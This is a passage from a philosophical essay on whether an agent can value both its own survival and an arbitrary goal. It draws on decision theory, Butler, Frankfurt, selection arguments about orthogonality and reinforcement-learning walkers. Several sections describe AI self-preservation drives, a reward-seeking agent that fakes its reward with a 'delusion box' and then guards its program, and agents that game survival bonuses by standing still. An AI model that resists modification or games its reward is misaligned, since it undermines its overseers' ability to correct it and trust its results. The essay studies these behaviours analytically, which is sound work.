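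If the robot must give up one paperclip to switch to B, it will, although it could have signed up for B without giving up any. A robot that foresees this will sign up for B at the start. It then expects 75 paperclips when it could have had 150 at a risk it considered acceptable, because it predicts that it wouldn't go through with C.

The floor also violates continuity at the threshold. If two plans each give the robot exactly a 0.90 chance of surviving, it prefers the one that makes 100 paperclips to the one that makes 50. But mixing even a tiny chance of certain destruction into the 100-paperclip plan puts it below the floor, so the robot then prefers the 50-paperclip plan.

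### Survival first, and paperclips as a tie-breaker

Strict priority satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity. Let X be surviving with 300 paperclips, Y surviving with 100, and Z being destroyed. The robot prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity then requires some nonzero chance of destruction small enough for the robot to risk it for the extra 200 paperclips. Under strict priority, no such chance exists, because the robot prefers certain survival to any gamble that might destroy it.

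Some people think they have preferences like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) considers someone who says they would never accept any chance of losing their life to gain $10. The same person would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being hit by a car.

Almost everything the robot does carries some risk to its survival, as crossing the street does for a person. Running a machine wears out a joint, and walking to the store room risks a fall. If standing still raises its chance of surviving from 0.990000000 to 0.990000001, it will stand still, however many paperclips it could have made. It still has the final goal of making paperclips, in the sense that it would use that goal to choose between options with exactly the same chance of survival, but it may never face such a choice.

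Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a more formal version of this complaint. An agent that won't accept any risk of a terrible outcome will give up a fixed amount to remove that risk, however small it is. An exploiter could demand 100 paperclips from the robot to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of destruction. The robot gets slightly more safety in return, so this isn't a guaranteed loss, and Gustafsson accepts that his argument is only almost a money-pump argument. He also mentions a strict-priority rule that satisfies the other three axioms and can't be exploited for a sure loss. He grants that if survival really were infinitely more valuable to the robot than paperclips, that might justify the trade.

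Strict priority is therefore odd but coherent. The robot can't score each outcome with a single number, but it can use a pair, one for survival and one for paperclips, and compare the survival numbers first, using the paperclip numbers only to break ties. Some philosophers defend similar rules for decisions about catastrophes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, while critics object that such rules are too sensitive to trivial differences.

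One way to give paperclips more influence is to let the robot ignore small differences in risk. For example, it could choose the plan with the better chance of survival when two plans' chances differ by more than five percentage points, and otherwise choose the plan that makes more paperclips. This is also a simple example of drives taking turns.

### A losing cycle of trades

A further plan, D, gives the robot a 0.91 chance of surviving and 200 expected paperclips. The robot starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for B if the robot gives up one paperclip. The chances of surviving differ by only four percentage points, so the paperclip drive determines the choice and the robot accepts. The same person then offers to swap B for D if the robot gives up another paperclip. The difference is again four points, so the robot accepts again.

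Now the person offers to swap D for A, for one more paperclip. The plans differ by eight points, enough to activate the survival drive, so the robot accepts. It is back where it started, with three fewer paperclips. Since it prefers B to A, D to B and A to D, it has no reason to stop trading.

Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a money pump. To show how such preferences could arise, Gustafsson gives the example of someone who takes sugar in their coffee. They can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so they prefer the smaller amount in each pair for their health. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and they prefer three.

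A robot that knew all the offers in advance could refuse the first one. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this simple money pump, but he argues that other sequences of offers can exploit even an agent that foresees them. The robot might also plan to refuse every trade and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that if it still prefers to trade when the time comes, sticking to the plan means choosing against its preference. If making the plan changes its preferences, it avoids exploitation only by giving up the preferences that made it exploitable.

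We could also remove the circle in the robot's preferences by describing its options more finely, so that A compared with B is a different option from A compared with D. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we can freely redescribe options like this, we can make almost any behaviour look consistent, and coherence stops being a standard that an agent could fail to meet.

Drives that take turns don't always produce this kind of cycle. If the trigger is a low battery rather than a comparison between plans, the robot's preferences are consistent at any one moment but inconsistent over time. They change as the battery runs down, so a trader could profit by buying the robot's generator when the battery is full and selling it back when the battery is low. The robot could also alternate between charging and working without having separate drives, if it had a utility function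 on which charging is worth more when the battery is low. So we can't conclude that an animal's preferences are incoherent just because it switches between feeding and hiding.

| Combination | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Strict priority for survival | Continuity |
| Minimum chance of surviving | Independence, and continuity at the edge |
| Bounded need | None, if the need concerns outcomes and not probabilities |
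| Drives that take turns | Transitivity, if the options compared determine which drive chooses |

By this standard, an agent with both self-concern and an arbitrary final goal can be coherent, so wanting two things for their own sake is not in itself a contradiction.

### Merging two sets of preferences

The weighted sum looked at first like just the simplest option. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives it a more special status, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was interested in how a society should combine the interests of its members. As Mongin (1994) states the result, suppose that each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and so do those of a social planner. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two options, the planner is too. Then the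 planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant:

$$u = \sum_i a_i u_i + b.$$

We can treat the robot as a society with two members, one that cares only about surviving and one that cares only about paperclips. The robot as a whole is the planner. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the theorem with two people dividing fruit, and much the same reasoning works here.

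Consider two bets on a fair coin. In the first bet, the robot survives and makes 300 paperclips if the coin lands heads, and it dies and makes none if the coin lands tails. In the second, it survives and makes none on heads, and it makes 300 but dies on tails. Both bets give a one-half chance of surviving, so the survival member is indifferent between them. Both give a one-half chance of 300 paperclips, so the paperclip member is indifferent too. The robot as a whole must then be indifferent, which means that

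$$\tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{alive}, 300) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{dead}, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{alive}, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{dead}, 300).$$

Let the value of being dead with no paperclips be zero. Then

$$U(\text{alive}, 300) = U(\text{alive}, 0) + U(\text{dead}, 300).$$

The value of having both survival and the paperclips is the sum of their separate values. The same argument holds for any number of paperclips. When survival isn't at stake, the robot has to rank gambles as its paperclip member does, so the value of paperclips rises in proportion to their number. This gives $G + kS$ again, up to a choice of scale.

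The theorem doesn't determine $k$. The version with indifference doesn't even require $k$ to be positive, so it allows a robot that has no self-concern or is averse to existing, much as the unrestricted formula did when $G$ could cancel $S$. To get positive weights, we must also assume that the robot prefers an option whenever one member prefers it and the other is indifferent.

The conditions are also open to question. A robot might think the first bet is worse because it could end up both dead and without any paperclips. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who similarly accept unanimous judgements about definite outcomes but not about gambles. Or the robot might care about the two things in combination, for example by valuing paperclips only if it is around to see them. Its utility would then be $G \times S$. Its preferences would satisfy all four axioms, but it wouldn't be indifferent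 between the two bets, because only the first gives it any chance of living to see paperclips.

Strict priority and the survival floor respect the shared indifference of the robot's two concerns, and they differ from weighted sums only because they break the axioms. So the robot can have at most two of the following: preferences that satisfy the axioms, respect for whatever its two concerns agree on, and something other than a fixed exchange rate between them. This is awkward for someone who thinks that survival is the basis of all concern, because at a fixed rate enough paperclips can always outweigh survival.

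### Whether a capable agent needs a single utility function

Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, disputes the inference that any sufficiently capable robot will end up with a utility function because it would otherwise keep losing things that it wants. AI safety researchers often cite theorems to the effect that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another it could have followed. Thornley examines these theorems and argues that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, connects the four axioms to a utility function but does not address exploitation. Deriving the axioms from the avoidance of exploitation requires money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions that may be false.

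Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they had been indifferent, they would now prefer the egg with the dollar.

The robot could have such gaps if it gave survival no exact weight. Suppose it prefers one plan to another only if the first has the higher weighted sum for every $k$ from 500 to 2,000. C is best at 500, B at 1,100 and A at 2,000, so the robot has no preference among the three, and adding one paperclip to C would not change that. It still has many other preferences. For example, it would never choose a 0.80 chance of surviving and 290 paperclips when C was available.

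Thornley suggests that an agent like this robot could avoid a money pump by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this policy, the robot might swap A for C, and then swap C for a version of A with one fewer paperclip, since it has no preference against either trade. Under the policy, it would refuse the second trade because it has already given up A, which it prefers to the version with one fewer paperclip. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, can work out what it would do later, and has transitive strict preferences. This makes the policy different from the resolute plans that Gustafsson criticises.

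A commenter answered Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and nobody can make money by taking it through a series of switches that ends where it began, then its preferences can't be cyclic. The commenter noted that having a price for every switch assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, so it doesn't show that the agent must maximise expected utility. The commenter agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition but thought the definition was strange. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes the disputed claim more precise and offers a proof that it is false in general.

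I think Thornley is right about the inference. It doesn't follow that capable agents will have gaps, and the robot whose drives lead it from A to B to D and back still has a problem. But a robot could care about both surviving and paperclips, and avoid wasting either, even if there is no fact about how many paperclips its survival is worth. The policy requires the robot to remember what it has turned down, and two such robots with the same preferences might choose differently because they have different pasts.

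### Butler on self-love

In the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the English clergyman Joseph Butler argued that concern for oneself can coexist with other desires and even depends on them.

Butler distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular affections, which are desires for things such as food, honour, revenge or the good of a friend. He points out that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food and not for stones. Happiness consists in satisfying desires like these, so if self-love drove out every other desire, a person would have nothing to enjoy and could not be happy. Butler adds that even a less extreme preoccupation with one's own happiness tends to be self-defeating, since people who constantly watch over their own interests miss pleasures within reach.

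He also thinks that self-love is no more opposed to one particular affection than to another. Helping a friend is no further from self-love than pursuing revenge or loving the arts, although people commonly suppose that self-love conflicts with caring about others. Any of the three pursuits can make a person happy or lead them "upon certain ruin".

This is close to the added-goal reply. Self-concern needs some other goal, and it seems not to matter much which one. Butler even considers someone who wants riches for their own sake, which is roughly his closest example to a paperclip maximiser. He calls this madness, but says it has as little to do with self-love as benevolence does.

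One objection is that a person could want pleasure above all, learn that eating produces it, and want food for that reason. The philosopher Elliott Sober raised this in *Hedonism and Butler's Stone* (1992). Butler may have shown that we have to want things other than happiness, but he hasn't shown that we want them for their own sakes. The robot's wish for paperclips could then be merely instrumental. A second objection is that some pleasures don't seem to depend on any earlier desire. Someone who walks past a bakery may enjoy the smell without having wanted it, and a life full of such surprises might be a happy one.

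The more serious problem is that Butler's self-love is a desire for happiness, while self-concern is a desire to persist. A person who wants only to be happy may have nothing to do until they want something else. But a robot that wants only to persist already has plenty to do, such as charging its battery, replacing its worn parts and avoiding falls. So Butler's argument can't show that a self-concerned mind must have another goal, although this doesn't affect his claim that it *can* have one.

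He also does not show that any goal would suffice. He says that happiness comes from objects that are "by nature adapted" to our affections, and human nature determines what those affections are. Anyone extending this to paperclips would need to explain how a mind could have a nature to which paperclips were adapted.

Butler also allows, at least for the sake of argument, that when we reflect calmly we can't justify any pursuit to ourselves unless we believe it will make us happy, or at least not unhappy. Self-love then works something like a veto. This is more like the survival floor than the weighted sum, because a pursuit that passes the test doesn't have to serve one's own interests any further.

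### Divided and wholehearted agents

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a kind of conflict that the axioms don't capture. A drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by this desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels defeated by the desire, even though it is his own in the obvious sense. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures because they care which of their desires move them to act.

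In his later essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt argued that conflicting desires aren't enough to make someone's will divided. A person might want to go to a concert and also want to see a film, decide that the concert matters more, and be at ease with having wanted both. If he instead rejects one of his desires, he may still feel it, but he no longer weighs it against the others. A person is wholehearted when he has settled which desires he stands behind, even if he still feels the pull of one he has rejected. Someone who hasn't settled this is ambivalent, and more information about the options won't resolve his ambivalence.

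Two robots with the utility function $G + 50S$ could differ in this way. One regards both its survival and its paperclips as worth having, and trades one against the other without regret. The other regards its wish to survive as a nuisance that makes it forgo paperclips whenever a slightly better successor is available. They make the same choices among A, B and C, and both satisfy every axiom. But if someone offered to remove their self-concern, only the second would want to accept, assuming its attitude towards its own desires is more than a feeling.

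A utility function could represent this difference if it covered outcomes in which the robot has different desires, but $G + kS$ covers only survival and paperclips. It leaves open whether the robot would keep both terms if it had the choice, and whether their weights would drift without anyone choosing to change them. A robot can be coherent every day while the value it places on its survival rises from 50 paperclips this year to 5,000 next year.

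## Whether self-concern would crowd out the other goal

An agent can weigh survival against paperclips consistently and still make hardly any paperclips. The robot that puts survival first, for example, uses its other goal only to break ties, which almost never arise. If self-concern always dominated like this, the added-goal reply would be true but nearly empty. A capable mind could have any other final goal, but that goal would hardly affect what it did.

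Self-concern might crowd out an agent's other goal because the agent can always make itself a little safer, or because some goals leave it with nothing to do except survive. Self-concern might also spread through competition, if the agents that care most about surviving are the most likely to survive.

### Safety that can always be improved

An agent usually has to exist to achieve its other goals, and no agent is perfectly safe. After the factory robot has replaced its frayed cable, it could buy a spare cable, then a generator, then a wall to protect the generator. Each purchase would make it slightly more likely to survive, so it seems the robot could spend everything it has on survival before it bends any wire.

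Something can be necessary for every goal without being worth unlimited resources. People need air for everything they do, but they don't spend all their money on it. The resources an agent should devote to safety depend on how much difference a little more would make.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the robot has 100 units of resources. It spends $x$ of them on safety and the rest on paperclips, which count only if it survives to deliver them. If $p(x)$ is its chance of surviving, its expected utility is

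$$U(x) = p(x)\left(1 - \frac{x}{100} + w\right),$$

where $w$ is the weight of its final self-concern. At $w = 1$, surviving is worth as much to the robot as all the paperclips it could make with the whole budget. At $w = 0$, it is a pure paperclip maximiser.

The robot should keep spending on safety until

$$p'(x)\left(1 - \frac{x}{100} + w\right) = \frac{p(x)}{100}.$$

The left side is the gain from one more unit of safety, which makes survival more likely, and the right side is the resulting loss in expected paperclips.

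With one kind of danger, $p(x) = 1 - 0.5e^{-x/10}$, so the robot has an even chance of surviving if it spends nothing, and about every seven units halve the remaining risk. With another kind, $p(x) = x/(x+10)$, and halving the risk soon takes far more units. Cutting it from 10% to 5% would take another 100 units, the robot's entire budget.

| Weight of final self-concern | Best safety spending, first danger | Best safety spending, second danger |
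|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | 15.5 (89% chance of surviving) | 23.2 (70%) |
| $w = 1$ | 22.4 (95%) | 35.8 (78%) |
| $w = 10$ | 39.8 (99%) | 95.4 (91%) |
| Safety takes the whole budget | near $w = 4{,}400$ | at $w = 11$ |

At $w = 10$, the robot values its survival ten times as much as all the paperclips it could make. It still puts about 60% of its budget into paperclips when facing the first danger, but less than 5% when facing the second. Its values are the same in both cases. The difference comes from how quickly putting more of the budget into safety stops improving its chance of survival.

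The safety spending at $w = 0$ is purely instrumental, because a pure maximiser protects itself only so that it can keep delivering. Self-concern therefore doesn't explain everything an agent spends on protecting itself. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 adds only about 7 units of safety spending in the first case and 13 in the second.

An agent that acquires more resources does not automatically spend them all on survival. Suppose the robot has a million units, faces the same dangers as before, and still values survival at ten times its maximum output. It should spend about 130 units on the first danger or 10,500 on the second, and the larger amount is only about 1% of its budget. A richer agent might face different dangers, since it could attract more rivals or have more to protect.

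The argument is much stronger if the agent expects a long life. Suppose that every year the robot gets a new budget of 100 units and faces the same danger. It can expect to survive $p/(1-p)$ years, and it values each of them as before. With the first danger, even a pure maximiser now spends 90 units a year on safety, because it can then expect about 16,000 years of production, compared with about eight if it spends 15.5. The robot spends its whole budget on safety once $w$ reaches about 0.1. With the second danger, the pure maximiser spends 50 units a year on safety, and the robot spends its whole budget on it at $w = 1$.

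So a modest self-concern could crowd out paperclips completely in an agent that might live for thousands of years. However, the first calculation assumes that the robot can keep halving its risk forever. If we add a 1% chance each year of a disaster that no spending can prevent, the pure maximiser spends about 52 units a year on safety. A robot with $w = 1$ spends about 64, and it spends everything on safety only when $w$ reaches about 44.

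Self-concern also doesn't dominate an agent whose need is bounded, such as the need for ten days of stored power. That agent would have no final reason to use resources to survive its sixteen-thousandth year, though it might still have an instrumental one. But an agent that puts persistence first spends everything on safety in all these examples, because every unit helps at least slightly. The domination argument therefore succeeds against that kind of self-concern. Against self-concern that trades off with the other goal at a fixed rate, the argument depends on facts about dangers and lifespans that nobody can supply in advance for every possible mind.

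### An agent that values only survival

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe an agent whose only goal is to survive, and they argue that agents with other goals can come to behave like it. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, and make it vulnerable by putting its program inside the world, where other things can alter it. For their survival agent, surviving means keeping its original program $c_0$. If $c_t$ is its program at time $t$, its utility at that time is

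$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

It tries to make the total as large as possible over a fixed number of future steps.

This agent has a reason to explore when it can do so safely, because knowing more about the world helps it avoid danger. But in some environments it stops exploring for good. Ring and Orseau imagine a world in which one action deletes the agent's program for a single step, and the world then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again. If the action later became harmless, the agent wouldn't find out, even if trying it would teach the agent something that helped it survive.

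A creature that cares only about staying intact may be too cautious to learn what it needs to know. A second goal might even help it survive by giving it a reason to explore. This is awkward for anyone who thinks self-concern is what makes a mind good at dealing with an open-ended world.

The survival agent corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the original weighted sum. Its possibility doesn't show that mixed agents tend to become like it, just as the possibility of a pure paperclip maximiser doesn't show that mixed agents tend to lose their self-concern. Ring and Orseau's discussion of an agent whose only goal is reward raises a bigger worry.

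Ring and Orseau give a reward-seeking agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. The agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum, so all it has left to do is prevent changes to its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to zero. The box also lets the original agent keep receiving information about the real world. Under these conditions, they argue, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the ideal survival agent. Their argument is informal and covers only this special case, though they expect the result to hold more widely.

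So an agent can devote itself to survival without valuing it for its own sake. This result depends on the agent getting the worst possible reward if it loses its program. By contrast, Martin and colleagues studied an agent that received only negative rewards, and it preferred death.

The outcome differs for agents with other goals. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent might find a safe place and then use the box to fake success, or it might achieve its goal in the real world, depending on the goal and the dangers. An agent that wants to predict its inputs can feed itself predictable ones, but then it can't see threats coming. An agent that wants knowledge has no use for the box, because it can't learn much from inputs it wrote itself. The risk of death makes it more timid, and it protects itself so that it can keep learning, but Ring and Orseau argue that it never becomes a mere survival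 agent, because staying intact isn't enough to teach it anything new.

Whether survival would crowd out paperclips therefore depends on what the robot wants. If it wants a signal that reports many paperclips, it can fake the signal and spend the rest of its existence guarding it. But the box is useless to a robot that wants actual paperclips, just as a tampered battery gauge was useless to an agent that wanted a charged battery. None of Ring and Orseau's agents has quite this goal, since they judge success by their own observations and actions. Still, the example of the knowledge-seeker suggests that survival needn't take over from a goal if the agent can't fake achieving it and can never complete it.

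The case is slightly different when an agent can finish its other goal. A robot that wants exactly a million paperclips, and also wants to go on existing, will have little to do except survive once it has made them. But self-concern hasn't crowded out the paperclip goal, because the robot has achieved it.

### Competition between agents

The remaining argument for domination is about selection among agents, not how any single agent allocates its budget. Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers. Through a random error, one loses the goal of making paperclips and is left with a tendency to keep itself in existence. Because it no longer wastes anything on paperclips, it gets better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point.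 The pencil may stay up for a while, but eventually something will knock it over, and it won't right itself.

Even a small handicap could decide a long competition. Suppose the two kinds of agent start in equal numbers, and making paperclips slows a population's growth by 1%. By the time the rivals have doubled 100 times, there are half as many paperclip makers as rivals. After the rivals have doubled 1,000 times, there are about a thousandth as many.

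If making paperclips would put a paperclip maximiser at a disadvantage against its rivals, it could postpone making them. While the competition lasted, it would spend its resources exactly as its rivals did, so it would not be at a disadvantage. It could start making paperclips once the competition ended. If the competition never ended, the maximiser would keep its goal but never make any paperclips, and survival would dominate its behaviour completely even though it had never valued survival for its own sake.

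Berglas draws the stronger conclusion that existing is the only ultimate goal anything has. On this view, an apple tree makes apples because that gets people to look after it, and a toaster that doesn't toast gets thrown away. These examples explain why certain things still exist, but it doesn't follow that those things want to exist. People keep toasters because they like toast, and the toaster has no goal of being kept. Similarly, even if an AI exists only because people want its paperclips, it might want nothing but paperclips.

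The philosopher Nick Land reaches a similar conclusion in his essay "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack discusses in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post critical of Land. Land thinks the tendencies Omohundro described, such as protecting oneself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently, serve no further ends and are the only real purposes. His reason is that every final value nature has produced began as a means and was then exaggerated.

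Pollack finds this history plausible but doubts that it determines what anyone can value. If there are no purposes beyond nature, he says, he is free to choose whatever goals he likes, and he might choose to love his neighbour.

Land's history may support the added-goal reply. An exaggerated means can become a desire for something that no longer helps with the original end. Curiosity presumably helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and it now leads some people to spend their lives on number theory. If final values are exaggerated means, there could be as many final values as there are ways to exaggerate a means, and most of them needn't be about survival or power.

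*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends a version of Land's view that relies more on competition. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that we should expect such a goal to last through realistic training, self-modification and rivalry. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals directly favour intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world will have an advantage.

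The proposed advantage of valuing capability directly is that the agent doesn't have to maintain an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. "Paperclip" is a concept that suits human-sized creatures who use paper. As a paperclip-making agent's understanding of physics becomes more sophisticated, it has to keep translating between its new description of the world and bits of bent wire. It must also keep treating paperclips as an end after learning that it acquired this goal by accident, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable.

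This translation may take very little effort. People have learned that a chair is mostly empty space, and they still recognise chairs easily. The essay accepts that a paperclip maximiser could do the translation and claims only that the extra work might make it lose a ruthless race. For that to happen, the race would have to be long and the competitors closely matched, and valuing intelligence for its own sake would have to use fewer resources than valuing paperclips. But thinking uses resources too, and an agent that loves intelligence might acquire far more of it than it needs to win.

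One commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* noted that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings well. If simple programs could replicate with few resources and copy useful tricks from one another, large numbers of them might outcompete a few very clever agents. One reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Both comments seem reasonable, and together they suggest that whether simple or clever agents win depends on what they are competing for.

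The argument also doesn't lead to self-concern in particular. In both Land's account and the essay's, the drive for greater intelligence ultimately wins, and self-preservation supports it. In the replacement test, an agent with that drive would have a reason to let a smarter successor replace it. If these accounts are right, the agent's concern for its own persistence might be crowded out along with its concern for paperclips.

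### Animals that die for something else

Natural selection has been shaping animals for hundreds of millions of years, and it doesn't seem to have made concern for their own survival dominate everything else. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal that threatens the hive, and Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upstream, spawn and die.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in the 1960s how selection can favour sacrifices for relatives. In its simplest form, his rule is that a gene for helping a relative can spread when

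$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ measures how closely related they are. Full siblings have an $r$ of one half, so a gene that leads an animal to die for its siblings can spread if the siblings gain more than twice as many offspring as the animal gives up. A worker bee gives up very little by this measure, because workers rarely reproduce.

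Selection, then, favours whatever gets copied, which often isn't the individual. Berglas gives an example that counts against his own conclusion. Bacteria spend energy releasing plasmids, small pieces of DNA that other bacteria take up. This benefits the genes on the plasmid but not the bacterium that releases it. Software that can copy itself might be similar. If a program has a thousand copies, selection could easily favour a willingness to lose one for the sake of the rest.

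These examples show that self-concern needn't dominate, but they don't show that every goal could survive alongside it. Bees evolved to die for their relatives because those relatives pass on genes they share. Natural selection wouldn't favor a bee that died for paperclips, because its death wouldn't help produce more bees like it.

Human beings are better evidence for arbitrary goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* uses examples such as birth control, monasteries, abstract mathematics and people who ruin their lives over chess to argue that intelligence changes inherited goals. But these examples also show that minds that selection produced, and that care about staying alive, can devote themselves to something that does little for their survival or reproduction. Someone who agrees with Land could say that evolution hasn't had time to remove these interests. That may be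 true, but a monk who keeps his vows until he dies has still kept a final goal for the rest of his life.

### Which minds are possible and which would win

Several people who commented on the April essay objected that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, while selection affects which minds become common. Similarly, the lack of wild polar bears in the Sahara doesn't show that polar bears are impossible. One critic thought that competition obviously wouldn't make every goal equally likely, and added that the thesis had never implied it would. On this reading, even the strong form is about how hard it would be for someone with a deep understanding of intelligence to design a mind with a given goal, not about whether that mind would defeat its rivals.

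The objection is correct about the thesis as Bostrom and Arbital state it, but people sometimes treat the thesis as a prediction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from the defensible claim about possibility to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and warns that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The selection argument is a fair response to anyone who makes that move. The added-goal reply doesn't make it, because that reply is also only a claim about possibility.

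If competition were the only way to produce a capable mind, there would be less difference between the minds that are possible and the minds that are likely to win. Froese and Ziemke think engineers can only create conditions in which an agent with something at stake forms itself. If those conditions had to include competition between many half-formed agents, selection would affect which final goals an agent could acquire. An enactivist who wanted to use the selection argument would need to defend the claim that competition is necessary, and someone who thinks designers can simply write in a survival term has no reason to accept that claim.

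Competitive pressure also exists only where there are rivals. If the paperclip robot were alone on a lifeless planet with plenty of sunlight and iron, it could spend part of its time making paperclips without a rival displacing it. It would still have to avoid rust and rockfalls, but the budget example showed that such dangers need not take up all its resources.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats a related case as the crux of the dispute. An agent with a pointless goal might win just once, gain control of everything and prevent any rival from arising. The essay argues that such an agent would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants, which would take a great deal of intelligence. This is probably true, but it shows only that the agent would need intelligence as a means. A reply in the comments adds that Rome and the British Empire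 dominated the worlds they knew but remained subject to selection, because they weakened from within and their parts went on competing. But an empire consists of many people with their own aims, and a single agent may not be divided that way.

Berglas would say that the agent is divided. An advanced AI would consist of many components and constantly replace old ones with better ones, so its components would compete even if the agent had no rivals. Which components win depends on who chooses them. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk ends up with cows that give a lot of milk, even if other traits would have helped them more in the wild. If the agent keeps the components that lead to more paperclips, competition among them will make it a better paperclip maker. It would have to guard against components that got themselves copied in some other way, as plasmids do, since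 those could spread without helping it make paperclips or stay alive.

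## Artificial agents given both a survival drive and a task

Researchers have built simple agents that have both a survival drive and another goal, though nobody can calculate in advance how the two will interact in every possible mind. Many of these agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their policy (their rule for choosing actions) to increase their total numerical reward. The most familiar examples are simulated robots learning to walk.

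### Robots that stand still

Humanoid is a simulated figure with two arms and two legs, and Hopper is a simulated robot with a single leg. Both are supposed to move forward as fast as they can without falling over. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid*, the documentation for a standard version of the task, gives the reward at each time step as

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - \text{penalties},$$

where $v$ is forward speed in metres per second and the penalties are for using or meeting large forces. The 5 points are a survival bonus, which the humanoid gets for as long as its torso stays between 1 and 2 metres off the ground. If it leaves that range, the episode ends and it earns nothing more. Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps.

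The humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second to earn as much from moving as it earns from staying upright. Ignoring the penalties, it gets 5,000 points for standing still through a whole episode. If it runs at 2 metres per second and falls after 500 steps, it gets 3,750. If it keeps that speed until the end, it gets 7,500. So running well earns more than standing still, but an agent usually runs badly at first, and running badly earns less than standing still.

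Some agents rewarded for survival learn to stay upright but not to do their task. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) describes an algorithm that makes random changes to a policy and moves towards the changes that earn more reward. On walking tasks with a survival bonus, it found policies that stood still for a thousand time steps. When the researchers subtracted the bonus during training, versions of the algorithm learned to walk. In *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022), a Hopper agent seemed to settle on doing nothing until time ran out. It earned about one point for each time step before a fall and averaged 989 points, compared with 581 for a conventional feedback controller.

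A bonus can also be too small. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated two-legged walker. With a bonus of 5, the walker stood still and neglected its other rewards. With no bonus, it learned to fall forwards. A bonus of 1 worked much better than either.

This last result shows that a reward for surviving can help an agent learn to do something else, since a walker that always falls at once has little chance to learn to walk. But the random-search algorithm learned to walk only without that reward, so the benefit depends on how the agent learns. The designers had also already chosen which joint angles and speeds the walkers would sense, so the walkers did not have to find them among unlimited other facts. The result therefore isn't evidence that self-concern helps an agent work out what is relevant.

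The humanoid's rewards favour running, so an agent that stands still has failed to find a better policy. A more capable learner with the same rewards could run. Standing still can look like self-concern crowding out another goal, but it differs from the budget example, where a robot that spent everything on safety was doing what its utility function favoured.

A designer can also leave out a separate survival goal. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compares two versions of Hopper. One has a survival bonus and ends the episode when the robot topples over. In this version, Farama Foundation sets both the bonus and the weight on forward speed to 1 by default. The other keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and lets the episode continue after a fall. The robot's only reason to stay upright is then that it earns nothing while it is on the ground.

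### When an added reward changes the best policy

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards a designer can add without changing what an agent ought to do. In one of their examples, an agent earned points for riding a simulated bicycle closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles because it gained points for moving towards the destination and lost none for moving away.

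Their solution is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to reward a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ again discounts later rewards. An agent that gains points by moving to a state with a higher potential loses them again when it goes back, so it can't profit by riding in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other added reward will change the best policy in at least some possible task.

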